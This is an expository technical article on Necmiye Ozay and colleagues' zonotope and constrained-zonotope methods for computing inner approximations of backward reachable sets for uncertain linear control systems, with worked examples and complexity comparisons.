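# Necmiye Ozay's scalable zonotope methods for computing backward reachable sets

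## The problem and the tools available before 2021

In control theory, the backward reachable set of a target is the set of states from which a controller can bring a system into the target in a given number of steps, whatever disturbances occur. The state is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment, such as the speed, pitch angle and altitude of an aircraft. The controller sets some inputs, such as the elevator angle. A disturbance is an unknown input, such as wind, for which the designer knows only the range. In *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021), Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, then both at the University of Michigan, gave a method for computing guaranteed subsets of these sets for linear systems, with examples of up to ten state variables.

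Backward reachable sets can be used to design controllers with guarantees. A controller that has the sets for one step, two steps and so on can steer the system through them in descending order and reach the target on schedule. The sets can also be used for falsification, the search for test cases in which an existing controller breaks a safety requirement. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin, Yang, Ozay and others, 2018) used a related set, the controlled invariant set, which contains states from which some control keeps the system safe indefinitely. The researchers sampled starting states from its boundary and found trajectories on which standard cruise-control and lane-keeping designs, as well as an open-source driving package, failed to stay safe. These tests are hard but fair, because safe control is still possible from the boundary and a failure can therefore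 be attributed to the controller under test.

Computing a backward reachable set exactly often takes too much computation, so it has to be approximated. If the approximation includes a state that the true set does not, a controller may start from that state even though some disturbance can make it fail. If the approximation only leaves out some good states, the controller rejects a few tasks it could have completed. Researchers therefore look for inner approximations, which are guaranteed to lie inside the true set (the papers call them "under-approximations"). Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025) explain in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* that when the target is unsafe, one instead needs an outer approximation of the states that cannot avoid it, so that none of them is classified as safe.

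### The recursion

Time runs in steps, and the next state depends on the current one by

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ew(t) + K.

Here u is the control input, which the controller picks from a set U, and w is the disturbance, which may take any value in a set W. A, B and E are fixed matrices and K is a constant vector. Starting from the target X₀, Yang and Ozay define

Xₖ₊₁ = { x : there is a u in U such that for all w in W, Ax + Bu + Ew + K lies in Xₖ }.

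The set Xₖ holds the states from which the controller can reach X₀ in exactly k steps. The definition uses "exactly k" because "at most k" would require taking unions, and a union of convex sets is often not convex. The quantifiers are ordered so that the controller commits to an input u before the disturbance takes its value, which may be the worst possible. The controller then sees the new state before choosing its next input, so the guarantee applies to a feedback strategy rather than a list of inputs fixed in advance.

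Two operations on sets turn the definition into a formula. The Minkowski sum X ⊕ Y consists of all sums of a point of X and a point of Y. The Minkowski difference X ⊖ Y, also called the Pontryagin difference, shrinks X to the points z for which z + y lies in X for every y in Y.

Write EW for the set of all vectors Ew, and BU likewise. "For all w" requires that the point Ax + Bu + K stay inside Xₖ whichever vector of EW comes on top, which is to say that Ax + Bu + K lies in Xₖ ⊖ EW. "There is a u" then requires that Ax equal some point of Xₖ ⊖ EW, minus K, minus some Bu. So Ax lies in (Xₖ ⊖ EW) ⊕ (−BU) − K. If A has an inverse, as it always does when the model comes from sampling a continuous-time linear system, it follows that

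Xₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹((Xₖ ⊖ EW) ⊕ (−BU) − K).

In a one-dimensional example, the state evolves as x(t+1) = x + u + w, the target is [−1, 1], the control u has size at most 0.5, and the disturbance w has size at most 0.2. Subtracting the disturbance from the target leaves [−0.8, 0.8], and adding the control gives X₁ = [−1.3, 1.3]. From 1.3, the control −0.5 leads to 0.8, and the disturbance then leaves the state between 0.6 and 1. From 1.35, the same control leads only to 0.85, and a disturbance of 0.2 then moves the state to 1.05, outside the target. Each further step back extends the set by 0.3 on either side.

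If the disturbance can reach 0.6, more than the control can cancel, the sets shrink. X₁ is [−0.9, 0.9], X₅ is [−0.5, 0.5], and X₆ is empty because X₅ is narrower than the disturbance's range. Adding the control before subtracting the disturbance at that last step would give [−0.4, 0.4], which is correct only for a different problem, where the controller sees the disturbance before choosing its input.

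### Polytopes and grids

For linear systems, the obvious way to carry out the recursion is with polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat faces. One can describe a polytope by its corners (vertices) or by linear inequalities, one for each face (the halfspace description). Inequalities suit the Minkowski difference very well, because one can subtract a set by moving each face inward by the furthest that the set extends in that face's direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes*, trace this rule to the late 1960s. However, the number of inequalities may grow exponentially after a Minkowski sum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that MPT3, a standard Matlab toolbox for polytopes, may return an error when adding two polytopes in four dimensions.

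One can avoid writing out the sum by collecting all pairs (x, u) for which the next state lies in Xₖ at every corner of W, then projecting this set onto x. Checking the corners is enough because Xₖ is convex. But projecting a polytope also takes a lot of computation, and Yang and Ozay put the practical limit at about four state dimensions. Describing polytopes by their corners instead of their faces doesn't solve the problem. As Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) point out in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. In ten dimensions, that is 20 faces and 1,024 corners. Algorithms that convert one description into the other take exponential time in the worst case.

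The Hamilton-Jacobi method represents the reachable set as the region where a certain function is negative or zero, rather than by its faces. It finds that function by solving a partial differential equation on a grid over the state space. It handles nonlinear dynamics and opposing inputs, so it is far more general than methods based on polytopes. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. At 100 points per axis, two dimensions need 10,000 points and ten dimensions need 10²⁰. A tutorial overview, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), describes direct use of the method as intractable in most cases for this reason. Wetzlinger and Althoff add that the grid has to cover the set, so the user must know roughly where the set lies before computing it.

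### Zonotopes, and why running time backwards fails

Researchers working on forward reachability, the prediction of where a system may go from a set of starting states, had met the same obstacle and got round much of it with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the zonotope's centre and the vectors g are its generators. In the plane, sweeping a point along one generator gives a segment, sweeping the segment along a second gives a parallelogram, and sweeping the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon. Every zonotope and each of its faces is centrally symmetric. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the dimension of the space.

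Zonotopes are attractive because common operations on them take little computation. Applying a matrix means multiplying the centre and each generator by it, and forming a Minkowski sum means adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. For example, the sum of a hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and a square with generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) is a zonotope with those five generators, and it can be formed without computing any corners. The saving is much larger in higher dimensions. A zonotope with p generators in general position in n dimensions has twice as many faces as there are ways to choose n − 1 of the p generators, according to a formula that Althoff (2015) uses in *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes*. With 100 generators in ten dimensions, that is about 3.8 trillion faces, while the centre and generators that fully describe the set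 contain only 1,010 numbers.

Forward prediction of an uncertain system without control inputs needs only these two operations, since the states that can follow a set X are AX ⊕ EW + K. Without disturbances, the same two operations also suffice for the backward computation, because the term ⊖ EW drops out of the recursion, leaving a sum and a linear map.

It fails when there are disturbances, because the backward problem is a game in which the controller and the environment take turns with opposite aims. In forward prediction, the environment picks both the starting state and the disturbance, and every state it can produce belongs in the answer. Adding the disturbance in the backward problem too would give [−1.7, 1.7] in the first one-dimensional example, which is the set of states from which the system reaches the target if the disturbance helps. Getting the correct set, [−1.3, 1.3], requires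 subtracting the disturbance.

Zonotopes are not closed under subtraction. In two dimensions, a non-empty difference of two zonotopes is again a zonotope, but Althoff gives a counterexample in three. He takes the zonotope with generators (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and subtracts one whose generators are a third of (−1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Some faces of the result lack central symmetry, so it is not a zonotope and no list of generators describes it. A backward recursion may therefore produce a set that is not a zonotope at its first step, and the rules that make zonotopes fast to compute with would then no longer apply.

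### Work on zonotopes before 2021

Althoff knew of no earlier published algorithm for the difference of two zonotopes. His algorithm moves each face of the larger zonotope inward by the extent of the smaller one in that face's direction. Some faces then become redundant because others cut them off. If every face that a generator helps to span is redundant, the algorithm deletes that generator. It then solves linear equations to rescale the remaining generators so that the faces are the right distance from the centre.

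The rescaling step assumes that the new zonotope has the same face directions as the true difference, but Althoff acknowledges that it does not. The result is an approximation that may extend outside the true difference, and Yang and Ozay object to this. The objection is serious in a recursion, because one such error removes the guarantee from every set computed after it. The method also requires listing faces, which generators were meant to avoid.

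Sadraddini and Tedrake supplied a test for whether one zonotope lies inside another that never looks at a face. Let the inner zonotope have centre x̄ and generator matrix X (its generators written as columns), and the outer one ȳ and Y. The inner lies in the outer if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

X = YΓ, ȳ − x̄ = Yβ, and the absolute values in each row of [Γ, β] sum to at most 1.

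Every point of the inner zonotope has the form x̄ + Xζ, with every entry of ζ between −1 and 1. Substituting gives ȳ + Y(Γζ − β). The condition on the rows keeps every entry of Γζ − β between −1 and 1, so the point belongs to the outer zonotope. Finding Γ and β is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved by computer in polynomial time.

The test can reject a zonotope that does lie inside the other, but the error is usually small. On more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, Sadraddini and Tedrake measured how much more they had to shrink the inner zonotope to pass the test than to fit inside the outer one. The loss was below 1 per cent in nearly 98 per cent of cases and never above 10 per cent. They expected it to grow beyond ten dimensions, where it can't be checked against the exact answer.

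The conditions are also linear in X and x̄, which is useful for backward reachability because the program can treat the inner zonotope as an unknown and search for a large one that fits. If D ⊕ EW fits inside Z, then D is an inner approximation of Z ⊖ EW. Yang and Ozay later used the test in this way to build an alternative to their own linear program.

They also wrote in 2021 that, to the best of their knowledge, zonotopes had not yet been used for backward reachability of uncertain systems, and that earlier combinations of reversed time with efficient forward tools covered only deterministic systems. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019), which they do not cite, is the closest earlier work. It treats linear systems with a constant drift, a control input and an adversarial disturbance, and computes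 zonotopes certain to lie inside the true set. The problem has the same ingredients but a different goal, which is to find starting states from which some control keeps the system inside a fixed box of allowed states at every step from 0 to T. There is no separate target to reach, and a path that leaves the box and comes back does not count. With the box [−1, 1], the small disturbance of the first example and a single step, the answer to this problem is [−1, 1], whereas the backward reachable set of the same interval is [−1.3, 1.3], because it includes states that start outside the box.

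Mitchell and colleagues also compute forwards. The user proposes generator directions, and one convex program chooses the centre and the length of each generator so that the forward reachable set stays in the box at all T + 1 moments. Checking that a zonotope lies in a box takes two inequalities per dimension, so the method needs no Minkowski difference. For a six-dimensional quadrotor model over 40 steps, they proposed 48 generators, and the program gave only 11 of them a scaling factor of at least 0.01. The same program would give an inner approximation of a T-step backward reachable set with a box as its target if the box constraint applied only at the final moment. The 2021 claim is therefore correct for the problem as Yang and Ozay pose it, but this earlier method came closer to solving that problem than the claim's wording suggests.

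The forward formulation lets disturbances accumulate uncorrected, because the control in the 2019 program responds only to the state's position along the original generators and ignores the directions that disturbances have added since. In the one-dimensional example, the combined reach of the disturbances grows from 0.2 after one step to 1.2 after six, which no longer fits in [−1, 1], so the program finds no set for a horizon of six steps. Yet a controller with a control authority of 0.5 can keep the state in [−1, 1] forever against a disturbance of 0.2. The backward recursion accounts for this because its controller responds to the disturbance at each step, but it must also compute a Minkowski difference each time.

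## The 2021 algorithm with zonotopes

Yang and Ozay keep the recursion in zonotopes by subtracting a somewhat larger zonotope instead of EW. They choose it so that the difference is also a zonotope and takes almost no computation. Subtracting a larger set makes the difference smaller, so the result lies inside the true set.

The method assumes that the target and the control set U are zonotopes with known generators. The disturbance set W can be any polytope, symmetric or not, but the user must supply both its corners and its halfspaces. The matrix A must be invertible. The method also assumes no constraints on the states that the system passes through on its way to the target; the 2022 extension added them.

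### One backward step

Let Zₖ be the zonotope computed so far, with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_N. Another zonotope is aligned with Zₖ if its generators are α₁g₁, …, α_N g_N, with every factor α between 0 and 1. Its centre may lie anywhere. The step begins with a search for a small aligned zonotope S that contains EW. This is a linear program:

minimise b₁α₁ + b₂α₂ + … + b_N α_N

subject to, for every corner wⱼ of W,

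s + θ₁ⱼg₁ + θ₂ⱼg₂ + … = Ewⱼ, with |θᵢⱼ| ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The unknowns are the centre s of the enclosing zonotope S, the factors α, and one multiplier θᵢⱼ for each generator and corner. The constraints put every corner of EW inside S, so S contains all of EW because it is convex. The user chooses the positive weights b, which are necessary because there is usually no single smallest enclosure. Shrinking S along one generator may require stretching it along another.

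Because αᵢ ≤ 1, S can be no larger than Zₖ. The program therefore has a solution exactly when some shifted copy of EW fits inside Zₖ, that is, when Zₖ ⊖ EW is not empty. If the program has no solution, no control can guarantee reaching Zₖ in one step.

The next operation is the subtraction Zₖ ⊖ S. Its result is the zonotope D with centre c − s and generators (1 − αᵢ)gᵢ. The proof takes two lines:

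1. D ⊕ S = Zₖ, because the generators (1 − αᵢ)gᵢ and αᵢgᵢ are parallel and together amount to gᵢ.
2. Adding a set and then subtracting it changes nothing when both sets are convex, closed, bounded and non-empty, so Zₖ ⊖ S = (D ⊕ S) ⊖ S = D.

The second line holds because the extent of a Minkowski sum in any direction is the sum of the two sets' extents in that direction. If z + S fits inside D ⊕ S, then z lies no further out than D in any direction, so z belongs to D. No such shortcut exists for two zonotopes with unrelated generators.

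What remains is the routine part of the recursion. The generators of BU join the list, K and the centre of BU come off the centre, and A⁻¹ multiplies everything:

Zₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹((Zₖ ⊖ S) ⊕ (−BU) − K).

The guarantee follows by induction. Z₀ is the target, so it equals X₀. Suppose Zₖ lies inside Xₖ. Because S contains EW, Zₖ ⊖ S lies inside Zₖ ⊖ EW, and this set lies inside Xₖ ⊖ EW because Zₖ lies inside Xₖ. Adding −BU, subtracting K and applying A⁻¹ to both sides preserve the inclusion, so Zₖ₊₁ lies inside Xₖ₊₁.

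### An example in two dimensions

In a simple example, the state is a cart's position and speed, and the control u, between −1 and 1, is its acceleration over one unit of time. Then A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0.5, 1). The target is a hexagon centred at the origin with generators (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The disturbance changes the position and the speed by up to 0.5 each in either direction, so EW is a square. All weights are 1.

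The program has 17 unknowns: twelve multipliers, three factors and the two coordinates of the centre. Its solution is α = (0.25, 0.25, 0), with the centre at the origin. To see why the diagonal generator (1, 1) is no help, consider the corner (0.5, −0.5). Its coordinates require 2θ₁ + θ₃ = 0.5 and 2θ₂ + θ₃ = −0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5 whatever θ₃ is, so α₁ + α₂ must be at least 0.5. (Moving the centre would not help either. Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the enclosure of a symmetric set can keep that set's centre at no extra cost.)

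| | Before the step | After subtracting S and adding the control | After applying A⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generator | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Second generator | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Third generator | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Control | – | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) |

In the last row, A⁻¹ produces (−0.5, 1), but reversing a generator's sign leaves the zonotope unchanged. Subtracting the disturbance reduces the area from 32 to 21, and adding the control happens to bring it back to 32.

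In this example the subtraction is exact. The true difference is the set of points (x, y) with |x| ≤ 2.5, |y| ≤ 2.5 and |x − y| ≤ 3, and the generators (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (1, 1) describe the same hexagon.

### Where the approximation loses volume

The example makes the method look better than it is in general, because the difference can fail to be a zonotope only above two dimensions, where some loss is then unavoidable. The loss comes from S, which may contain points that no disturbance produces. Subtracting S, taking the Minkowski sum and multiplying by A⁻¹ are all exact.

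If the disturbance is the subtracted zonotope in Althoff's three-dimensional counterexample, the true difference has volume 304/81, or about 3.75. With unit weights, the enclosing program has a range of optimal solutions, and the resulting zonotopes keep between 63 and 84 per cent of that volume, depending on which solution the solver returns.

That disturbance is large compared with the set. If it is ten times smaller, every optimal solution keeps about 98 per cent of the true volume. This fits Yang and Ozay's defence of the method, that disturbances are usually small compared with the set they are subtracted from. But the loss occurs at every step, and later steps start from the reduced set.

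Poor weights can cause a loss even in two dimensions. Suppose the generators are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), and the disturbance moves the state along the diagonal by up to (0.5, 0.5) either way. Removing the diagonal generator would give the exact answer, a square of area 16. With unit weights, the penalty for this is 1, while the penalty for shortening each of the other two generators by a quarter is only 0.5. The program therefore shortens those two, which leaves an area of 15. Weighting each generator by its length would have given the exact answer.

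When the disturbance set is a box, the paper proposes a different rule for the weights. It expresses each generator in the coordinates of the disturbance, sums the absolute values of the entries and subtracts the largest. Generators that point along an axis of the box get low weights, which makes sense because they enclose the box with little waste. However, a generator exactly parallel to an axis gets a weight of zero, although the program requires positive weights. In the cart example the weights would be 0, 0 and 1, and α₁ could then take any value from 0.25 to 1 without changing the objective. An implementation needs a small positive minimum weight to rule this out.

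To measure the loss, Yang and Ozay run a companion recursion that gives an outer approximation. It subtracts an aligned zonotope that lies inside EW instead of around it, so too little comes off and the result contains the true set. If EW is given by the inequalities Hx ≤ h, the program is

maximise d₁ log α₁ + d₂ log α₂ + …

subject to Hs + |HG|α ≤ h and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1,

where G has the generators of Zₖ as its columns, |HG| is the matrix HG with every entry made positive, and dᵢ is the length of gᵢ. Each inequality says that the inner zonotope's furthest point in one face's direction stays behind that face. The program is convex but not linear. The paper writes it with the halfspaces of W rather than EW, which is correct when E is the identity, as in its aircraft models. For other matrices one has to use the halfspaces of EW.

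The volume between the two approximations is an upper bound on the loss, but it can overestimate it. The logarithm keeps every factor above zero, so in the cart example, where α is about (0.185, 0.185, 0.131), the inner zonotope includes some of the diagonal generator. The outer approximation of the difference then has an area of about 22.0, while the inner approximation already has the true area of 21.

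### Reducing the order

Each backward step adds as many generators as U has. This growth is linear, but long horizons still produce sets that are slow to process and store. Order reduction limits the number of generators, and the reduced zonotope must lie inside the original to preserve the guarantee.

The paper replaces two generators gᵢ and gⱼ with either their sum or their difference. In the original zonotope, the multipliers in θᵢgᵢ + θⱼgⱼ are independent. Using gᵢ + gⱼ restricts them to be equal, and using gᵢ − gⱼ restricts them to be opposite, so the result is a subset with one fewer generator. One can repeat this until the order is low enough.

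The heuristic merges the two generators that span the parallelogram of smallest area, so it tends to pick generators that are short or nearly parallel. This makes sense in the plane, where the area of a zonotope is four times the sum of the areas spanned by all pairs of its generators. Merging two generators removes their term from the sum, and by the triangle inequality the rest of the sum can only stay the same or shrink. The rule therefore minimises a lower bound on the lost area, though not necessarily the lost area itself.

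In the cart example, the six pairs span areas of 2.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. The smallest belongs to (0, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose sum is (0.5, 0) and whose difference is (−0.5, 2). Using the sum would cut the area from 32 to 12, while using the difference cuts it only to 30.

To choose, Yang and Ozay express both candidates in terms of the remaining generators, using a right inverse of their matrix, and keep the candidate with the larger coefficients. The coefficients tend to be large for a long vector in a direction that the other generators cover poorly. Those of (−0.5, 2) are 1 and 4/3, which form a vector of length 5/3, while those of (0.5, 0) are 1/3 and 0, which form a vector of length 1/3. The algorithm therefore keeps (−0.5, 2). The merger removes a triangle of area 1 at the corner (3.5, −1.5) and another at the opposite corner, and merging any other pair would have removed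 at least as much area.

The paper describes all existing order reduction techniques as producing outer approximations, but some earlier work produced inner ones. Sadraddini and Tedrake, whom it cites for their containment test, had already formulated inner reduction as an optimisation over all the new generators at once, and used it to reduce a zonotope in the plane from twelve generators to four. Their problem is not convex, so they solve it by alternating between two groups of unknowns, and the result depends on the starting guess. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, also presented inner reductions and noted that techniques for ordinary zonotopes already existed. Merging pairs of generators is cruder than optimising them all together, but it needs no solver or starting guess.

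### Choosing the control

The sets are useful only if a controller can find the input that each one promises. Suppose the system is at a state x in Zₖ₊₁. The controller looks for an input u in U and multipliers θ between −1 and 1 such that

Ax + Bu + K = d + θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + …,

where d and the vectors h are the centre and generators of Zₖ ⊖ S, saved from the offline computation. This is a linear program, and the construction of Zₖ₊₁ ensures that it has a solution. The equation places the predicted next state inside Zₖ ⊖ S, so the actual next state is in Zₖ whatever the disturbance does. The controller measures that state and solves the next program, and after k + 1 steps the system is in the target.

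Suppose the cart is at position 3.5 with speed −3.5, a corner of Z₁ that lies outside the target. Without control the next state would be (0, −3.5), and only u = 1 brings it into the reduced hexagon, at (0.5, −2.5). The disturbance can then put the position anywhere from 0 to 1 and the speed anywhere from −3 to −2, all of which is inside the target. Away from the boundary, more than one control usually works. From (2, −2), any control between −0.5 and 1 works, and the designer could add an objective to the program to select the smallest.

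### The size of the linear program

Most of the computing time goes into finding S. If W has M corners and Zₖ has N generators, the program contains MN multipliers, so its size is linear in N. The difficulty is M, which doubles with each separate disturbance if W is a box. For a system with ten states, W has four corners if there are two disturbances and 1,024 if there is one on each state.

The alternative that Yang and Ozay built from Sadraddini and Tedrake's containment conditions avoids corners. It looks directly for an aligned zonotope D, as large as possible by the sum of its factors, such that D ⊕ EW passes the test for lying inside Zₖ. W must then be a zonotope, with N_W generators, say. The matrix Γ in the test has a row for each generator of Zₖ and a column for each generator of D ⊕ EW, which makes N(N + N_W) unknowns. The size no longer depends on the number of corners but is quadratic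 in N. (The paper gives the number of constraints as proportional to N plus the state dimension, but this counts each row of a matrix equation as one constraint. A solver has to satisfy every entry separately.)

Judged by the leading terms, the corner-based program is smaller when M is less than N + N_W. With 100 generators and a ten-dimensional box, it has 102,400 multipliers, compared with 11,000 entries of Γ in the other program. A six-dimensional box has only 64 corners, so the corner-based program is smaller once there are more than 58 generators. A six-dimensional system with two controls and a box as its target starts with six generators, gains two per step and reaches 58 after 26 steps. Order reduction caps N and so limits the growth of both programs.

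The alternative can also fail where the corner-based program succeeds. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a pair of zonotopes in three dimensions, one inside the other, that fails the test until the inner one shrinks by 0.85 per cent. If the inner one is EW and the outer one is Zₖ, the alternative finds no solution and the recursion stops, although the true difference is not empty. The inner zonotope has only eight corners, and the corner-based program can find an enclosure by checking them.

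## The 2022 extension to constrained zonotopes

The 2021 method lets the system pass through any state on its way to the target. Most real systems have to avoid some states: an aircraft, for example, must stay above a minimum altitude. If Xsafe is the set of allowed states, each backward step ends with an intersection:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xsafe ∩ A⁻¹((Xₖ ⊖ EW) ⊕ (−BU) − K).

A constraint usually cuts the set on only one side, so the remaining set is no longer symmetric. For example, if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the constraint x + y ≤ 1 removes the corner (1, 1) of the square and leaves a pentagon of area 3.5. Because a zonotope is symmetric, one that fits inside the pentagon must also leave out space near the opposite corner, and the largest has an area of 3. Yang and colleagues therefore switched to constrained zonotopes, which J. K. Scott and colleagues had introduced in 2016 for state estimation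 and fault detection.

### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope is the set of all points

c + θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + … + θ_N g_N, with every θ between −1 and 1 and Aθ = b.

The centre and generators are as before, but the multipliers must also satisfy the linear equations Aθ = b. (The 2022 paper also uses A for the dynamics, but from here on it means the constraint matrix.) Without equations the set is an ordinary zonotope, and with enough of them it can be any polytope.

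Most operations still require little computation. Linear maps and Minkowski sums work as they do for ordinary zonotopes, except that a Minkowski sum also keeps the equations of both sets. Checking whether a point belongs to the set requires solving one linear program.

Intersection with a halfspace h·x ≤ a becomes easy too. It takes one extra generator, equal to zero, and one extra equation. The zero generator does not move the point, but its multiplier takes up the slack in the equation. In the example θ₁ and θ₂ are simply x and y, and the new equation is

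θ₁ + θ₂ + 1.5θ₃ = −0.5.

Setting θ₃ = −1 gives x + y = 1, the boundary of the halfspace, and setting θ₃ = 1 gives x + y = −2, the lowest value in the square. Values of θ₃ in between give every value of x + y between −2 and 1. In general, let d be the gap between a and the lowest value of h·x on the zonotope with these generators and no equations. The new multiplier has the coefficient d/2, and the right-hand side of the equation is a − h·c − d/2.

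Each halfspace in the state constraint thus adds one generator and one equation per backward step, even if the set already lies inside the halfspace. To avoid this, Raghuraman and Koeln suggest first checking whether the halfspace's boundary intersects the set, which takes two linear programs.

### Why there is no fast exact difference

The Minkowski difference is the only operation in the recursion without such a rule. Raghuraman and Koeln give an exact method, based on an earlier result by Althoff. For each generator g of the disturbance, it shifts the set by g and by −g and intersects the two copies. Each intersection doubles the number of generators. If the set starts with 100 generators and the disturbance has ten, the set has 102,400 generators after one backward step and about 105 million after two.

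Yang and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact difference in every case unless P = NP. Their proof uses the fact that a zonotope Z lies inside a constrained zonotope C exactly when the origin belongs to C ⊖ Z. Given a description of the difference, a linear program can check whether it contains the origin, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the difference would also decide containment in polynomial time. Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that deciding containment is co-NP-hard, even for two ordinary zonotopes, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

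The result rules out any method that quickly finds a small description of the difference in every case, but it leaves open whether such a description exists. It also applies to the difference of two ordinary zonotopes, so Yang and Ozay could not have removed the losses of the 2021 algorithm just by storing its results as constrained zonotopes.

Low dimension helps only to a limited extent. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that the exponent in the running time of an exact containment test must grow in proportion to the dimension. Listing corners is therefore essentially the best method. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

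Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that checks approximately whether a zonotope fits inside another set. The algorithm either finds a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer set, or reports that the inner zonotope fits once the outer set is enlarged by a factor of order √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. It has a small chance of wrongly reporting a fit. They know of no better factor, even for two zonotopes with known generators. Yang and colleagues use the linear test of Sadraddini and Tedrake, which can miss a fit but never wrongly reports one.

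### Enclosing the disturbance first

Yang and colleagues look for an inner approximation with the same structure as C, in which generator i and column i of A both shrink by a factor δᵢ. The direct approach is to maximise these factors while requiring that the inner set plus EW pass Sadraddini and Tedrake's test for containment in C. For ordinary zonotopes this is a linear program, because the unknown factors appear only in the inner set's generators. For constrained zonotopes they also appear in the inner set's equations, which the test multiplies by other unknowns. These products make the program bilinear, and no polynomial-time method is known for bilinear programs in general.

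Unknown factors in the outer set cause no such products. So, as in the 2021 algorithm, the first step encloses the disturbance in a scaled copy of C, and the second subtracts that copy. EW must now be a zonotope. Write c′ for its centre and G′ for its generator matrix. After simplification, the first step is the linear program

minimise the sum of |Γᵢⱼ| over all entries of Γ

subject to GΓ = G′, AΓ = 0, and the absolute values in each row of Γ summing to at most 1.

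Let σᵢ be the sum for row i. The second step multiplies generator i and column i of A by 1 − σᵢ, moves the centre to c − c′, and leaves b unchanged.

Each column of Γ expresses one disturbance generator in terms of the generators of C, and the condition AΓ = 0 ensures that the equations still hold after a disturbance is added. A disturbance with multipliers ζ shifts the multipliers of C by Γζ, which changes the i-th one by at most σᵢ. The second step therefore reduces the bound on the i-th multiplier from 1 to 1 − σᵢ. Any point of the result has the form c − c′ + Gδ, where |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − σᵢ and Aδ = b. Adding a disturbance c′ + G′ζ gives c + G(δ + Γζ). The multipliers of this sum lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy A(δ + Γζ) = b, so the sum belongs to C.

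This argument holds for every Γ that meets the constraints, not just the optimal one. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) later used this freedom to replace the linear program with a closed formula.

The program is also much smaller than the corner-based one from 2021. With 100 generators and a ten-dimensional box as the disturbance, Γ has 1,000 entries, while the corner-based program has 102,400 multipliers. However, the corner-based program allows different multipliers at each corner, and the new one requires them to depend linearly on the disturbance. The new program can therefore miss an enclosure that the corner-based one finds, as could the corner-free alternative from 2021.

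### The cut box

Suppose the disturbance moves each coordinate of the pentagon by up to 0.2, so that G′ has the columns (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The condition GΓ = G′ fixes the first two rows of Γ as (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). For AΓ = 0, each column must satisfy 0.2 + 1.5γ = 0, so both entries of the third row are −0.133, which leaves no free entries in Γ to optimise.

| Multiplier | Generator before | Entry of A before | Row sum | Generator after | Entry of A after |
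|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| θ₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| θ₃ | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.267 | (0, 0) | 1.1 |

The new equation is 0.8θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ + 1.1θ₃ = −0.5, or x + y = −0.5 − 1.1θ₃, so x + y is at most 0.6. The result is the square of half-width 0.8 cut by x + y ≤ 0.6, with an area of 2.06. This is the exact difference, because the disturbance can change x + y by up to 0.4. Replacing the pentagon with the largest zonotope inside it before subtracting would have left an area of only 1.56.

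### When the result is exact

The same constrained zonotope has many descriptions, and the two-step method can give a different answer for each. Yang and colleagues proved that every constrained zonotope has a description for which the answer is exact. One such description is built by starting with a large enough box and cutting it with each of the set's halfspaces in turn, as in the example. The box must be centred at a point around which the disturbance fits inside the set. The method also detects when the true difference is empty, because either the program has no solution or the resulting set is empty.

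With this description, the method reproduces the classical rule for halfspaces. Each face has its own slack multiplier, and multiplying the row sum for that multiplier by its coefficient gives how far the disturbance reaches towards the face. For the cut in the example, this distance is 0.267 × 1.5 = 0.4. Scaling the column moves the face inward by that amount.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the description needs every face of the set and there may be exponentially many. The difficulty is in listing them. As Eisenbrand and colleagues note, containment is easy to check when inequalities describe the outer set.

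For small sets, the longer description can be worthwhile. Given two ordinary zonotopes without equations, the two-step method returns another ordinary zonotope, so it still cannot compute the exact difference in Althoff's three-dimensional counterexample. But the larger zonotope in that example has only 12 faces, and describing it with 15 generators and 12 equations instead of four generators gives the exact difference.

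Staying exact over many steps is harder. In the rich description, G stacked on top of A forms a square, invertible matrix, which leaves only one possible Γ. If U is an ordinary zonotope, adding the control appends columns to this matrix but no rows, so the next step starts with a matrix that is no longer square. Vinod and colleagues consider it unclear whether one can efficiently recover a rich description from an arbitrary one. Yang and colleagues suggest enriching the description gradually, but leave this to future work.

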